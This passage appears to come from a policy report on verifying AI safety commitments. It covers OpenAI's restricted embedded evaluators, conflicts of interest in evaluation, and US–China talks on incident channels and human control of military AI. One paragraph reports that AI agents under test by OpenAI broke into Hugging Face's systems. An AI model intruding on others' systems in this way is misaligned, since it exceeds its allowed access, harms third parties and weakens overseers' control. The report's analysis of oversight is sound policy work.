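OpenAI's first four evaluators have less freedom. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce test AI models for dangerous behaviour, and Goodfire studies what happens inside them. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, and Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward. OpenAI says the work also supports its commitments under the White House accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

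OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo Research on grounds of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it chooses which employees Apollo may speak to. Apollo can publish what it learns from staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo may also say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, objected that no evaluator can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such work, that evaluators may ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

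Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes OpenAI's choice of partners and its decision to act voluntarily, but concludes that the terms fall short of what Altman promised. That seems fair, since few employees need permission to talk to their colleagues. A company with something to hide could accept the narrower terms more easily, so OpenAI's acceptance is weaker evidence of its good faith, though it doesn't show that OpenAI has more to hide than Anthropic.

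Both companies also choose who examines them. Anthropic is paying for an evaluation by the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators wrote an open letter objecting to embedded evaluators having other significant business with the companies they assess. A treaty inspectorate would avoid this problem if member states paid for it jointly.

Access is also of limited use if inspectors can't analyse what they see. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers investigated, with six days on site in total. According to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), an article in Mother Jones, whose publisher has sued OpenAI, they left much of the analysis to AI agents because they had so much material. One of the three,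 Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. An inspectorate for a US–Chinese agreement would have far more records to read, so it would probably depend on AI in the same way. Each government would then have to trust the software to analyse the records accurately as well as to keep them secret.

#### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In late September the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel between them for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements promising another exchange by or in November. On 11 November, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two sides would share AI testing methods and create a direct alert channel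 for serious incidents.

An incident channel depends on each government's own reports. In Vaynman's terms, it is light monitoring, like India and Pakistan's promises to notify each other of missile tests. It might stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it can't show whether either side has withheld information. Shared testing methods could become more useful if they led to joint trials of monitoring equipment, but the announced plans don't include such trials.

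Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites a Chinese state news report that Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. This is consistent with Bessent's account but less specific. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

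The understanding on military AI would be very hard to verify. From outside, a strike that an officer approved looks the same as one that software launched alone. Even a record of human approval might show only that somebody pressed a button in the second allowed. To learn more, inspectors would have to study how each country's armed forces make decisions in battle, which both countries have strong reasons to keep secret. The two leaders could easily agree on the principle because neither had asked the other to prove compliance.
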